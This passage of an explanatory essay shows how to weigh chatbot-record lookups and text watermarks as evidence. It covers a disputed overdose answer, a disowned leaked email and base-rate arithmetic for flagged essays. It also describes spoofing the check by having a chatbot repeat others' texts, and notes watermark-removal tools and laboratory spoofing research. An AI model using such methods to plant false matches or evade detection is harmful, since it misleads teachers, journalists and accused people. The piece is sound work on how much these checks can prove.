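Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot advised taking 5,000 milligrams of a painkiller, and that the provider's check found a match. The most important evidence is the stored original. If the dose there is 500 milligrams and the rest is the same, someone added a zero, and the model didn't give the dangerous advice.

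The provider keeps the record and has an interest in the outcome, so readers may reasonably suspect that it changed the entry after the story appeared. A fingerprint isn't enough to rule this out, because the original and altered versions may have nearly the same one. If the provider had published a cryptographic hash of each output when the model produced it, an outsider could confirm that the entry hadn't changed. An independent auditor with access to the record and its backups could also help, though people would then have to trust the auditor.

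If the stored original does contain the overdose, the model produced the harmful words. The prompt still matters, because the user may have asked for a villain's speech in a novel, or for a copy of a text they had written. The provider may not have kept the prompt, but the person who complained may still have the conversation. A newspaper should ask to see all of it before publishing, preferably in the person's account rather than as a screenshot.

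The newspaper could also submit the same prompt again. If the model repeatedly gives the overdose, the accusation becomes much more credible. If it gives a safe dose 100 times in a row, the true rate of overdoses could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. The provider may also have updated the model since the original conversation.

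### A leaked statement that its supposed author disowns

Suppose a newspaper publishes an embarrassing email from an executive, who says a chatbot wrote it. She submits the email to a provider's check, which reports a match.

If the model produced the matching output only after the leak, the match is almost no evidence that the model wrote the email. Once the story is public, many people will paste the email into chatbots to translate, shorten or correct it for their own articles. The record may soon contain hundreds of near copies, even if nobody meant to help the executive.

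An output from before the leak is more interesting, but it could support either side. If it came from the executive's office, she or her staff probably used a chatbot to draft or polish a genuine email. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that if communications teams have Claude clean up or translate press releases they wrote themselves, the releases could carry an AI signature. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of a watermark to detect, while a translation is watermarked throughout. A lookup would probably recognise the chatbot's version in both cases.

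If the earlier output was generated for someone with no connection to the executive, the match supports her story, since a forger may have used the model to invent the email. But someone with early access to a genuine email could have pasted it into the model before leaking it, as the classmate did with the essay.

Whether she sent the email matters more, and there is better evidence for that. Recipients may have their own copies. Many mail servers also digitally sign outgoing messages, and a valid signature shows that the company's server sent that text. Neither the signature nor a chatbot's record shows who typed it.

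### How the same result means different things in two schools

Even if nobody is trying to deceive the check, how much a match proves depends on how common AI writing is. In a set of 10,000 essays, for example, a check might wrongly flag 1 percent of the human-written ones and correctly flag 95 percent of the AI-written ones. That detection rate is roughly what Rijo reports for OpenAI's watermark on 400-token psychology passages at the same false positive rate. A lookup would have its own rates, but the arithmetic is the same.

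| | 5 percent AI-written | 30 percent AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 500 | 3,000 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 475 | 2,850 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flagged essays that humans wrote | 16.7 percent | 2.4 percent |

With an equally accurate check, about one flagged essay in six is a false positive when AI wrote 5 percent of the essays, and about one in 42 when it wrote 30 percent.

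The calculation is easier with odds. A match multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by

detection rate / false positive rate = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

If AI wrote 5 percent of the essays, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 1 to 19 before the check and 5 to 1 after a match. The same formula works for a single student. If her drafts and earlier work suggest only a 1 percent chance that she used AI, a match raises that chance to about 49 percent. This assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the evidence in her drafts.

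Checking with several providers makes false positives more common. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together in some way by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. A teacher with access might soon test an essay against five companies' models at once. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays and their errors are independent, 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent, of human essays will trigger at least one detector. At a school where AI wrote 5 percent of the essays, false matches would then be about as common as correct ones.

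### Why spoofing makes the error rate unreliable

A stricter lookup would reduce accidental matches. Suppose it still catches 475 of the 500 AI-written essays but accidentally matches only one human essay in 100,000. The 9,500 human essays would then produce about 0.1 false matches on average, so a teacher could expect roughly one match in 5,000 to be wrong.

Now suppose that before the deadline, a few students have a chatbot repeat 20 of their classmates' essays. The lookup matches all 20, and about one match in 25 is now wrong, 200 times as many as the teacher expected. Yet a new test of the lookup on randomly chosen human essays would give the same low error rate as before.

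If a is the share of human essays that match by accident and s is the share that someone has planted in the record, a match multiplies the odds by about

0.95 / (a + s)

Developers can measure a and reduce it with a better encoder or a higher threshold, but neither change affects s. With 20 planted essays out of 9,500, s is about 0.2 percent. At that rate, a match can't multiply the odds that the model wrote the text by more than about 450, even if a is zero.

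Nobody can measure s in advance, because it depends on who wants to cause trouble and whose texts they can get. It also varies a lot between people. It may be practically zero for a student whose drafts nobody else has seen, but far higher than the school's average for one who shares a folder with a hostile classmate.

The published error rate is even less informative when someone sends a newspaper a text with a positive result attached, because the newspaper can't tell how many other versions the sender tested.

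There seems to be no public report of anyone spoofing a deployed check on text. This is only slightly reassuring, because few people can use the detectors yet and a successful spoof looks just like a correct match. The visible demand so far is for evading detection. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) describes tools that appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement, including a project with more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of these tools only strip metadata or hidden characters, which doesn't affect a watermark in the choice of words.

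MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had spoofed text watermarks in the laboratory, with a success rate of about 80 percent, after learning the patterns from a model's answers. The same group later tried its attack on SynthID-Text, the Google method that Claude's watermark is a version of. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* concludes that SynthID-Text is hard to spoof, although the researchers hadn't adapted their attack to it. Piggyback spoofing, however, doesn't require learning the pattern.
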